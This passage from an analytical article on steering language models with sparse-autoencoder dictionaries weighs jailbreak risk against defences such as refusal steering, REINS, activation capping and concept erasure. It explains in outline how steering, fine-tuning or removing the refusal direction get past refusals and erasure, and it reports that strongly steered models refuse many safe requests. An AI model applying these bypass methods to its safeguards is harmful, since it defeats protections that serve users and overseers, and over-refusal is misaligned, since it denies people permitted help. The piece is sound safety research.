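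In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, the vectors kept most of their effect on jailbreaks even without their overlap with the refusal direction. If the same holds for other models, perfectly protecting that direction would prevent only a small part of the damage. Mishra and colleagues also tested a hardened version of Llama 3 8B that resisted a simple text attack but not steering.

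The missing test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could add the same 1,000 random directions that Korznikov and colleagues used on the original model to each defended model, and compare the harmful compliance rates. Testing SAE features takes more care. A defence that changes the activations may also make an existing dictionary less accurate, so old features might seem less harmful only because they no longer fit the model. A fair test would include a dictionary trained on the defended model, since an attacker could train one. Researchers would also need to check that the answers stay coherent under steering.

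### Turning refusal up

Providers can use steering as a defence by keeping refusal features active all the time. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* measures the drawbacks of this approach. The table compares two strengths of steering in Phi-3 Mini with a written instruction to consider safety before answering.

| Measure | No intervention | Moderate steering | Strong steering | Written instruction |
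|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Successful jailbreaks over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model much safer on single requests, but few providers would accept the side effects. With strong steering, the model refused two thirds of safe requests, and its MMLU score was close to the 25% that guessing would give. The written instruction was less effective on single unsafe requests, but it stopped slightly more of the longer jailbreaks than strong steering did and hardly affected general ability.

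The steered model scored lower on the knowledge and mathematics tests because it gave more wrong answers. The researchers found no refusals in its answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. Turning up a feature for philosophy could do even more damage than turning up refusal, so the drop seems to come from strong steering in general and not from a trade-off between safety and ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60% to 80%, while the MMLU score fell from 68% to 59%.

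Applying defensive steering only when a prompt classifier rates a request as risky or uncertain would preserve normal quality for most ordinary requests. But in the content route the prompt is harmless, so the classifier would not be expected to trigger the defence. A service that lets users steer would also have to base the decision on their steering settings.

A user who runs the model at home can leave out the refusal steering, because it isn't part of the weights. On a hosted interface, users could turn the same features down unless the provider locked them, and even then they might get a similar effect with other features. The paper didn't test either case. It notes that someone could use feature steering to amplify harmful behaviour, but argues that this requires access to the weights and adds little to what retraining already allows. That argument is reasonable for open models, but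 it doesn't cover hosted steering interfaces, which give users this control without the weights.

### Weakening the harmful answer as well

Turning up refusal may not be enough when a harmful request is convincingly disguised, because the features that support the harmful answer remain active. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore first lets the model begin its answer normally and identifies the features that support that beginning. It then restarts the answer with those features switched off and, for the first few tokens, turns up features linked to refusal.

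Doing both also helps keep the answer readable. If a program only switches off the features that support a harmful answer, the model may produce incoherent text. Turning up refusal at the start steers it towards a coherent refusal instead, and stopping after a few tokens avoids some of the damage that constant steering does.

To test REINS, Ding and colleagues built a collection of 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks, each with a safe counterpart. They report that earlier SAE methods either had too little effect or reduced harm mainly by making the model incoherent. REINS substantially reduced harmful answers, produced many more proper refusals and largely preserved general ability. It also outperformed the earlier SAE methods on three existing collections of harmful requests.

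These results come from base versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion parameters, which haven't had the usual training to act as assistants. The researchers also revised their requests until the larger model complied with most of them. Without steering, it gave harmful answers to about 90% of the final set. The results are therefore better evidence that steering can add refusals to a model that rarely refuses than that it can strengthen a well-trained assistant.

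The method also takes more computation than a fixed steering vector, because it has to start each answer twice and trace which features contributed to the first attempt. An optional gate reduces computation and protects ordinary answers by applying REINS only to prompts that look risky. Like other defences that depend on the prompt, the gate would probably not activate in the content route.

REINS could face a similar problem even without the gate. If the first attempt runs without the user's steering, a harmless prompt will produce a harmless beginning, and the program will find no harmful features to switch off. To avoid this, a provider would have to run the first attempt with the user's steering applied. Ding and colleagues designed REINS for users who write prompts, so it is unclear whether it can withstand a user who steers.

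Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave REINS out. The researchers have also released their dictionaries in *REINS-SAE* and warned against treating them as a general safety system. They report how accurately the dictionaries rebuild activations, but note that good accuracy doesn't establish that any particular feature is safe.

### Setting a minimum instead of pushing

Constant steering changes every activation, including those that needed no correction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a gentler method called activation capping. The assistant axis is a direction that tracks how far a model is behaving as its usual assistant and not as some other character. Capping sets a minimum for the reading along this axis and changes an activation only if its reading is too low:

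x' = x + max(0, τ − x · v) · v

Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum reading. If τ is 2, an activation with a reading of 3.5 stays the same, and one with a reading of 0.5 goes up to 2. Ordinary steering with a strength of 1.5 would raise both readings by 1.5.

The researchers based the minimum on 912,000 samples in which models acted as either the usual assistant or other characters. They recommend the 25th percentile of these samples, which is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped several at once.

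*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums set with English text don't carry over to other languages. If a language's normal reading is below the English minimum, capping will constantly change ordinary answers in that language. If it is far above, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect. A provider would therefore need to check the minimum in each language it supports.

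Capping has an advantage over constant steering when users can steer too. If the provider applies it after the user's change, it raises any reading below the minimum back to the minimum, however strongly the user steered. For example, suppose a provider sets a minimum refusal reading of 2, and an activation has a reading of 3. If a user steers with a strength of 10 along a direction whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.3, the reading falls to 0, and capping raises it back to 2.

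But a cap protects only the reading it is applied to. With a cosine of −0.03, the same steering would lower the reading from 3 to 2.7, and the cap would do nothing, even if the steering weakened refusals in some other way. So capping the refusal reading would probably help most with traits such as sycophancy and least with apparently unrelated features. A user who runs the model on a home computer can also skip the cap.

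### Keeping removed concepts out of pictures

In image models, too, it matters whether the provider or the user changes the activations last. SAeUron, a 2025 method, applies an SAE to the image model's activations during noise removal. It finds features that are much more active in pictures of an unwanted concept than in other pictures, and gives them negative strengths when they activate. In tests by Cassano and colleagues, this removed nearly all nudity but left visible artefacts in many pictures.

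Interpret-then-Deactivate, also from 2025, uses an SAE on the text encoder. It represents an unwanted concept as a combination of features and switches off those that distinguish it from concepts the model should keep. A prompt that doesn't activate those features can pass through unchanged, so the method has a built-in check on the prompt. This check helps a provider when users can only write prompts, but not when a user adds the concept later, in the image network.

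A simplified calculation shows why the order matters so much. Suppose a half-finished picture has a reading of c for a forbidden concept, the safeguard subtracts a fixed amount s, and the user adds a. The final reading is then

c − s + a

If the safeguard subtracts s from the reading and the user adds a, the user can cancel the safeguard by setting a equal to s, whichever change comes first. A safeguard that instead resets the reading to zero works for any a, but only if it acts after the user's change. If it acts before, the final reading is a.

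On a hosted interface, a provider should therefore remove forbidden concepts after the last point where users can steer, and should reset the activations of those concepts' features instead of subtracting a fixed amount. SAeUron's rule falls between resetting and subtracting, since it responds to active features but pushes them below zero. Even a reset covers only the features on the provider's list. Users might still get the concept from a near-duplicate feature or from a combination of features that look harmless, as in Goodfire's example of the cat's head.

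Resetting features may also leave more artefacts when users steer, because the safeguard and the user would push the same activations in opposite directions. A provider should test the safeguard on harmless concepts first, to avoid producing prohibited images. For example, it could forbid dogs, let testers try to add them through steering, and count how many pictures contain dogs and how many are spoiled by artefacts.

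When a provider releases the weights, SAE-based removal offers almost no protection against deliberate misuse, because users can run the image model without the SAE. Erasure that changes the weights is harder to avoid. But Shi and colleagues brought back some erased concepts, including nudity, by steering with their own dictionary, so the erased models had evidently kept part of what is needed to draw them. Filtering the concept out of the training images might leave less to recover, though a user could still add it by retraining the model.

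## How much does a public dictionary add to the risk when the weights are already open?

A public dictionary probably adds little to the risk from an open model, because anyone with the weights can already remove the model's refusals by retraining or editing it. The dictionary mainly helps people who want to steer towards a particular theme and couldn't find the right direction themselves. But one early argument for publishing dictionaries relied on open models being too weak to do serious harm, and that assumption needs rechecking as models improve.

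### Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with dictionaries for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. The announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), presents it as a way to help safety researchers study problems such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy, and doesn't discuss misuse. It illustrates how a model judges a suspicious message by showing a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails. Templeton and colleagues had used a similar feature to make Claude 3 Sonnet write a scam email, so the same dictionary entry can serve detection or misuse.

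Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a more technical post, gives advice on which dictionaries suit steering. The research team also says it has made basic SAE research a lower priority, though it still hopes other researchers will find the tools useful.

Alibaba's Qwen-Scope followed in April 2026, with 14 sets of dictionaries for seven Qwen models. Alibaba Cloud promotes it partly as a way to control a model's answers "without requiring explicit natural language instructions". This is convenient for developers, but a prompt filter can't check this kind of control. The examples in the technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), are harmless. Turning down a feature for Chinese removed stray Chinese text from an English answer, and turning up one for classical Chinese changed the style of a story.

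The Qwen-Scope files contain the SAEs' weights but no labels, so users have to work out which feature stands for a concept or rely on other people's labels. The software side is easier because Alibaba supplies a small demo program that people can run themselves, and a public code library, documented in Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, loads the files directly.

### What can Qwen's terms enforce?

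In the model card for its Qwen3.5 27B dictionaries, Alibaba's Qwen team prohibits using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research. It also prohibits producing or spreading harmful information that violates public order, good morals and socialist core values, such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory or incendiary content. Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use the tools and bears the legal liability. Qwen uses the same wording for the dictionaries of a second model.

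Automatic termination ends a person's legal permission to use the files, but the files keep working. Qwen would also have to find out about the misuse, and someone who steers a model at home sends nothing to Alibaba. Withdrawing the files wouldn't help much either, because a direction in this model is 5,120 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes, and people could pass it on in an ordinary message.

The terms should have more effect on companies and hosting sites, which Alibaba can identify and which have something to lose. Alibaba could, for instance, ask a website to remove a steering tool built for pornography. But the wording is vague enough to cause problems for honest users too. Read literally, the ban on interfering with capabilities could cover a company that steers its product's writing style, a use similar to those Alibaba advertises. The card leaves the final interpretation to the project's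 owner.

The terms also apply only to Alibaba's own dictionaries. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) offers an independent one under Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict the purpose of use. Collecting the activations and training the SAE took about four hours. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* describes another outsider's dictionaries, which cover all 64 layers of a newer model. These were trained only on programming text, and the versions with more training were worse at rebuilding the model's written reasoning. Home-made dictionaries may therefore be narrower than official ones.

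### What people can do with the weights alone

Suppose that N people want to misuse an open model. A share s of them can get past its safeguards with the weights alone, a share s′ can do so with the weights and a dictionary, and each success does an average amount of harm h. The dictionary then adds harm of

N × (s′ − s) × h

If 1,000 people try to get around the filter and a public dictionary raises the share who succeed from 60% to 62%, it adds 20 successes. The added harm is small if nearly everyone who succeeds with a dictionary would have succeeded without one, or if the model can't help much with anything dangerous.

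Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) is the main reason to think s is already high. Brugere and colleagues found that 100 training steps on harmful examples removed most of each of the seven defences they compared. People can also remove the refusal direction from the weights without a dictionary. Only one person has to do either of these for each model, since others can download the changed file.

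| Route | What a person needs | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, programming skill and enough hardware to train the model | A permanently changed model, which may also have new knowledge |
| Editing out the refusal direction | Two sets of requests, some programming skill and enough hardware to run the model | A permanently changed model |
| Downloading a changed model | Enough hardware to run it | The same model without the work |
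| Steering at home with a dictionary | The dictionary, some programming skill and enough hardware to run the model | A temporary, adjustable change that can reduce accuracy |
| Steering on a website | A browser | A similar change, within the site's limits |

Steering can't teach a model facts it never learned, and strong steering damages its accuracy. *Qwen-Scope* reports a related limit. When the Qwen team tried to steer models into writing better answers for training, steering alone didn't produce correct answers to problems that need precise reasoning in several steps, and it could make the text less fluent. Bad behaviour was easier to induce, so the team steered models into repeating themselves endlessly and then trained them not to.

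This suggests that steering is a poor way to make a model competent at a dangerous task. It is less reassuring about refusals, because someone who steers only to weaken a refusal still relies on the model's existing abilities for the answer. If weak steering is enough to overcome the refusal, the answer may be almost as accurate as usual.

The claim that steering adds no knowledge also needs a qualification for models that have undergone unlearning, which is training meant to make them forget dangerous facts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the unlearning methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Tools for examining and changing a model's internals might help someone recover it, but downloading the original model would be much easier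 if it is still available.

### Is Goodfire's argument from 2024 out of date?

In December 2024, Goodfire argued that the leading open models of the time didn't seem capable enough for publishing their dictionaries to meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons and persuasion. It promised that, as it scaled up its work, it would track these risks and develop safety evaluations as the basis for a responsible scaling policy.

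Goodfire was in effect arguing that h was small, but it gave no test results. It was also writing about models like Llama 3.3 70B. Open models have improved greatly since then, and some have more than a trillion parameters, so the argument needs testing before it can be applied to a current model. Size alone doesn't show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or persuade large numbers of people. But much smaller models can be useful in biology. Google DeepMind mentions C2S-Scale, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters that helped discover a potential pathway for cancer therapy.

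Goodfire has steered a much larger open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations for three billion tokens at one layer, about 33 terabytes after compression, and trained an SAE on them. Collecting the activations takes six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours. A small company could afford to rent that much computing time, but the figure excludes the engineering and the SAE training.

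Goodfire could turn features up or down while Kimi K2 was writing its reasoning. The company says a prompt usually changes a model's answer but not the reasoning behind it. Steering the reasoning could matter for safety, because whether a reasoning model refuses depends partly on what it writes before it answers.

The demonstration suggests that dictionary steering isn't limited to small models. But Goodfire gave no success rates and reported no tests of refusals, so the demonstration isn't evidence that steering makes Kimi K2 dangerous. The post doesn't offer the dictionary for download or mention the safety evaluations Goodfire had promised.

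Even if h is now much larger, the harm a dictionary adds still depends on s′ − s. This difference could be greater for a very large model than for a small one, because fine-tuning takes much more memory than running the model, while steering takes hardly any more. The difference would shrink once someone published a version of the large model without refusals.

### What labels and websites change

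A labelled dictionary is most useful for adding content, since random directions won't reliably supply a chosen theme. Labels let a beginner start by searching for a word, instead of having to collect example texts, run them through the model and test the features that respond.

Neuronpedia, which lists more than 40 models, makes this easier still. Besides steering models, visitors can search its features and vectors by the meaning of their labels, or enter a text and see which features it activates. The site doesn't have to offer all of this for every dictionary. On its *Qwen Scope* page, visitors could browse Alibaba's features but couldn't run their own text through the model, because Neuronpedia had not enabled live inference.

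The larger the model, the more hardware a steering website saves its users. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed. A steering website is therefore mostly a convenience for small models, but for the largest ones it could give control to people who would otherwise have to rent a powerful server.

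An easy-to-use website could also increase N, because some people who would never download a model will try a slider out of curiosity. Simple precautions probably work best on these people, so the filters and limits a hosted service can apply are worth having even when determined users can avoid them.

### Single neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Keeping a dictionary private protects less if the model already contains something similar. Most layers of a language model include thousands of simple units called neurons. For each token, a neuron computes one number and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights. Together, the m neurons in a layer add

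h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₘwₘ

to the activation, where hⱼ is the strength of neuron j and wⱼ is its direction. This has nearly the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but the directions come with the model. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to jumbles of unrelated things.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3 32B have one main job. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activity and what counts as a single job.

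In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the activation, not only what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In their second post, they found that neurons in open models steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

*Neuron Persona Library*, an independent project, steered Qwen3 8B by pushing each of its 442,368 neurons up and then down, asking the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. When the project reran 580 clear cases under slightly different conditions, 536 replicated. The test used a single harmless question and relied on a language model to sort the replies, so it isn't evidence about refusals. But visitors can search the results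 for a persona and see which neuron produced it, and building the library didn't require training an SAE.

People are also labeling neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6 35B. Given only a description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site added 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community.

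These labels can have the same weakness as labels for SAE features. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name John when the text is about either a Gospel author or a password-cracking tool. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, shows why neurons don't make a whole model easy to understand. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Steering is less demanding, since a single neuron can sometimes change an answer. The reply didn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

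If the findings about steering hold up, a company that keeps its dictionary private mainly makes steering less convenient. Skilled users could steer with neurons or train an SAE themselves. Beginners would lose more, but only until someone published good neuron labels for the same model.

### What defenders gain

Public dictionaries also let outsiders find safety problems. For example, Korznikov and colleagues needed Goodfire's dictionary to show how poorly a feature's label predicts whether steering with that feature weakens refusals.

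The Qwen team measured a more direct benefit. It looked for safety-related features that existing training examples rarely activated, then generated new examples to activate them. In one comparison, models trained on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of these targeted ones scored 77.75 on safety. The score was 72.00 when untargeted synthetic examples replaced the targeted ones, and 71.75 with 8,000 ordinary examples. The targeted examples also gave better results than the untargeted ones on general knowledge and mathematics. Alibaba could have achieved this useful gain without publishing the dictionary, but publishing it lets other developers of Qwen-based models do the same.

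Public demos can also help test defences. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a demo of activation capping in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. They invited readers to attack the capped model and acknowledged that it wasn't unbreakable. Outside attacks can reveal weaknesses that a defence's developers missed.

Neuronpedia has argued that raising the chance of a good outcome from advanced AI by even 0.01% would save a great many lives in expectation. Lowering that chance by the same amount would lose as many, so the argument supports releasing public tools only if they help defenders more than attackers. That seems likely for dictionaries of open models. An attacker needs only one way past a refusal and usually has easier ones than steering features, whereas an auditor who wants to know why a model misbehaves has fewer alternatives to looking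 inside it.

Neurons may become one of those substitutes. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So if neurons make keeping a dictionary private less protective, defenders also lose less when a company doesn't publish one.

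### Has anyone misused a released dictionary?

Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud, Goodfire and Neuronpedia mention no cases of misuse in their announcements and posts about these tools. That is weak evidence, since none of them has records of steering that people do on their own computers. Some dictionaries may also have very few users. Kroonen AI's had nine downloads in a month. Neuronpedia is better placed to look for misuse because people steer models on its servers, and it could publish how often they try to produce prohibited content.

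Researchers could also measure s′ − s directly, without producing anything harmful. They could train an open model to refuse questions about gardening and give volunteers a day to get accurate answers out of it. One group would have only the weights, another would also have a labelled dictionary, and a third would use a steering website. Including both beginners and experienced programmers would show whether the dictionary lets more people succeed or only saves time for those who would have succeeded anyway.
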